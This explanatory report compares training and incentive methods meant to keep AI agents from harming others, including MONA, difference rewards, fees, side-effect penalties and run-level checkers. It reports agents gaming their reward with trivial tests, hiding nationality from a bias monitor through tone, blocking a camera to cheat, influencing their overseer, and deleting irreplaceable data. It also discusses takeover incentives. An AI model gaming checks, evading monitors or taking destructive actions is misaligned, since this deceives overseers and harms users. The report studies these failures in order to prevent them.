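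*Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that a model that cares only about reward within an episode has no incentive to support a takeover that would pay off after the episode ends, say in six months. This argument works only if the model really doesn't care about anything beyond the episode. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that short-sighted agents are also more likely to give up power once they have finished with it. But it predicts that people will want AI systems for long-term tasks, such as running factories, which creates pressure to build agents with longer horizons.

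Very short-sighted agents may still seek short-term power instead of long-term power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows mathematically that the discount factor γ affects which actions gain an agent power. When γ = 0, in a simple class of environments, the actions that gain the most power are those that leave the most options open at the next step.

The trading simulations support part of the safety case for short planning horizons, since agents exploited trend-followers only once they could plan ahead. In the energy experiment, however, agents that looked only one night ahead would drain the reserve. A developer might therefore want an agent that acts usefully over the long run but has no incentive to form long-term plans of its own.

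### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that tries to achieve this. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. MONA rewards each action only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

An overseer, either a person or another model, estimates how useful each action will be later. Training sets the discount factor γ to 0 between steps, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

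In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, but the program then scores 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is 1.9, against 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA leaves the program's score out of the reward for writing the tests, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the agent has no incentive to write trivial ones. If the overseer gives even slight approval for covering more cases, MONA favours thorough tests.

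The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the agent wrote simple tests and earned high measured rewards, but its programs did badly on separate tests it never saw. With MONA, it earned lower measured rewards but wrote better programs.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but wrote that an English applicant with identical figures had "very little disposable income". A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, the model scored roughly as well as possible without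 using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

The last experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera and push in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the released data that ordinary training led to this cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and that MONA never did.

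Under MONA, an agent cannot learn an excellent strategy if the overseer doesn't see its merit in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move in the board game Go that experts first took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected test answers instead of working them out. The researchers consider the method unnecessary for the AI systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones.

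The overseer must also judge an action without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the loan agent learned to influence that copy and the cheating returned. They therefore disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight, and consider an overseer's foresight safer for future systems. The better choice depends on the failure a developer expects. Hindsight helps when raters can't predict an outcome but can recognise a bad one. But it is risky if the agent can fool the rater by influencing the outcome, for example by steering customers towards products whose faults appear only after the simulation ends.

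Replacing a perfect overseer with a realistic one may be difficult. Heath trained models to predict approval in the grid experiment. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million, so too little training may partly explain the poor performance.

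For the failures in this report, MONA moves the problem from the agent to the overseer. An overseer who works only for the assembly department might approve an order of 100 bearings that an overseer who knows maintenance needs 40 would reject. In the energy experiment, the overseer would have to know how the reserve regrows.

### Rewarding each agent for its contribution

Longer horizons make an agent account for its own later results. A developer can make it account for other people by rewarding it for how much it changes everyone's combined results.

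Suppose n agents use a shared data link for their owners. Each owner gains 10 − n dollars, because every extra user slows the link for all of them, and agents that stay out gain nothing. A ninth user still gains $1 and a tenth breaks even, so self-interest brings in nine or ten. The total gain is

G(n) = n(10 − n)

which is highest at $25, with five users. Now suppose training rewards each user with the total minus what the total would be without that user:

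G(n) − G(n − 1) = n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n

| Users | Gain to each owner | Total gain | Reward for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6 | $24 | 3 |
| 5 | $5 | $25 | 1 |
| 6 | $4 | $24 | −1 |
| 9 | $1 | $9 | −7 |
| 10 | $0 | $0 | −9 |

When an agent joins and brings the number of users to n, its reward is its owner's gain, 10 − n dollars, minus $1 for each of the other n − 1 users it slows down. The subtracted amount is exactly the external cost that a self-interested agent would ignore. The fifth agent gets $1 for joining and a sixth would get −$1, so entry stops at five.

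A difference reward is the system's total outcome minus an estimate of what the total would have been without the agent. Nobody can observe that second total, but designers can calculate it when they have a formula for the outcome. In a supply chain, they would have to simulate how every other firm would have ordered without the agent.

The method can also leave a group stuck. Suppose two agents can each use an old or a new file format. The total is 4 if both use the old one, 10 if both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. When both use the old format, switching alone would reduce the total from 4 to 0, so neither agent has a reason to switch.

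Owners may not want agents with difference rewards either. If five self-interested agents and five with difference rewards can use the data link, the self-interested five join and their owners take the whole $25, while the other five correctly stay out and earn nothing. A company running all ten agents could accept this, but competing companies probably would not unless they shared the gains.

### Charges for harm to others

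A fee can produce the same result without retraining anyone's agent, as long as the agents' objectives include money. If using the data link costs $4.50, a fifth agent still gains 50 cents, but a sixth would lose 50 cents. The fee doesn't reduce the total gain, since somebody receives the money.

Whoever sets the fee has to know roughly how much harm an extra user does. At $2.50, seven agents join and the total falls to $21, while at $7.50 only two join and it falls to $16. The right fee also changes with demand and the link's capacity. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) points to one way of finding the right fee, a system called the AI Economist. Its planner learns to set taxes for agents that adapt to them, in order to raise social welfare, which someone still has to define.

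Charges are harder to apply when nobody can see what an agent did. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, compare this with an employer who cannot see how hard a miner works. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 in gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger amount from one third to two thirds. A fixed wage gives the miner no reason to work hard, but a $100 bonus for the larger amount does, which raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

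An owner who can't see an agent's actions could similarly reward it for visible results. This aligns the agent with its owner but not with outsiders. If harder mining also pollutes a river, the miners' bonus makes the pollution worse unless their employer has to pay for it.

### Penalties for side effects

A developer may not know in advance what an agent could damage. Penalties for side effects are meant to discourage damage in general, so that the developer doesn't have to specify a separate penalty for each kind.

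Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. Suppose a robot is in a room where a box can be on the left or right and a vase can be whole or broken, which gives four possible states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the box brings no penalty because the robot can move it back. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight of 10, breaking the vase lowers the robot's reward by 5, so the robot will accept a detour around the vase that lowers its reward by 0.1.

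Attainable utility preservation doesn't require a list of every state. The developer chooses some extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and the agent estimates how well it could achieve each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is

λ × the average of |value after the action − value after doing nothing|

where λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty matters. Because the penalty ignores the direction of a change, it also discourages an agent from gaining abilities it doesn't need.

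Both methods need a reliable prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also need a suitable penalty weight, since an agent penalized too heavily does nothing useful.

Side-effect penalties can also miss harm to other people. After the stockpiling agent buys all 100 bearings, it can still hand 40 to maintenance. Relative reachability may not penalise it for hoarding them, because it can still reach that better situation. Attainable utility preservation might penalise the order, but only if some of the extra goals depend on bearings.

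Shared resources also make "doing nothing" a poor comparison. If three households are draining the energy reserve, it will run out soon whether or not the fourth household draws from it. Each agent can then correctly conclude that its own effect is small, even though the four together cause the whole loss.

### Judging whole runs

Developers can also reward or select agents based on the result of a whole run. This can expose harm that isn't visible in any single step, but the agent learns little from a poor final result unless someone can tell which steps caused it.

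*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six leading models could find the first mistake in an agent's run. People had marked that mistake in each of 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. The highest accuracy was 26.8 per cent on software runs and 32.3 per cent on computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs became longer. The six models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

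Finding the first mistake is useful because errors tend to follow earlier errors. In software runs, 3 per cent of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40 per cent after a wrong one. However, about 43 per cent of failed runs had no single turning point, so even a perfect search for the first mistake would leave many failures unexplained.

Rahman and colleagues also trained Scout, a small model that checks every step and found an agent's first mistake more accurately than the leading models did. Using Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on one computer-use benchmark and from 75.6 to 78 per cent on a software benchmark.

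Scout's training shows how easily a reward can omit something important. Suppose a checker's reward is the average of the share of correct steps it recognises and the share of mistakes it catches. A checker that calls every step correct scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 without catching any mistakes. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, which gives that checker 1 × 0 = 0.

But Scout's training labels don't cover harm to others. A step counts as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution to the task. By that standard, the stockpiling agent's order is correct, because assembly receives the bearings it ordered. A checker trained on such labels could choose a harmful run because that run completes the task well.

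A separate safety audit by the same researchers found 65 unsafe actions, some of them in runs that had passed. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The benchmark still scored the run as a success. Of the 65 unsafe actions, three quarters were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77 per cent.

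An evaluator therefore has to know which people and systems to examine, and for how long, as well as whether the agent finished.

### When the result depends on the whole group

Even a well-designed reward for one agent may not produce good results among many. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that good performance among agents that adapt to one another is "an equilibrium property of the coupled system". An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that persists because each participant is responding to the others.

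In one hypothetical case, three AI booking services compete for restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to get its own users as many confirmed seats as possible. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand seems high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, even though every system performs its assigned task.

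Standard training hides this problem because it assumes a fixed environment, in which the chance of reaching a state s′ from a state s after an action a is always P(s′ | s, a). Once other agents respond to a new agent's policy π, that chance depends on the policy and becomes P_π(s′ | s, a). An agent can therefore do well in training by exploiting a pattern that disappears when others react. Trivedi and colleagues add that the more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

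Manheim describes a related failure, accidental steering, in which several agents push a system into a harmful state that none of them could have caused alone. Testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

In the file format example, the same pair of agents can settle on a total of 4 or 10 depending on where they start, so training one agent cannot guarantee a good result. Training still matters because it affects how agents respond to one another. Models from different companies cooperated at very different rates in the same games, and entry to the data link stops at five when every agent has difference rewards. The argument therefore counts more against relying on one well-trained agent than against training agents for group settings.

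Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing agents alongside other agents that adapt, and designing both the agents and the rules they operate under. Such rules include circuit breakers, shared information and penalties for overuse. For example, restaurants could charge a deposit that users lose if they don't turn up. If an extra booking is worth $2 to a user, a $5 deposit makes it a bad deal no matter how the booking agent was trained. The agents might then sell unwanted bookings to one another, and the restaurants would have to change the rule.
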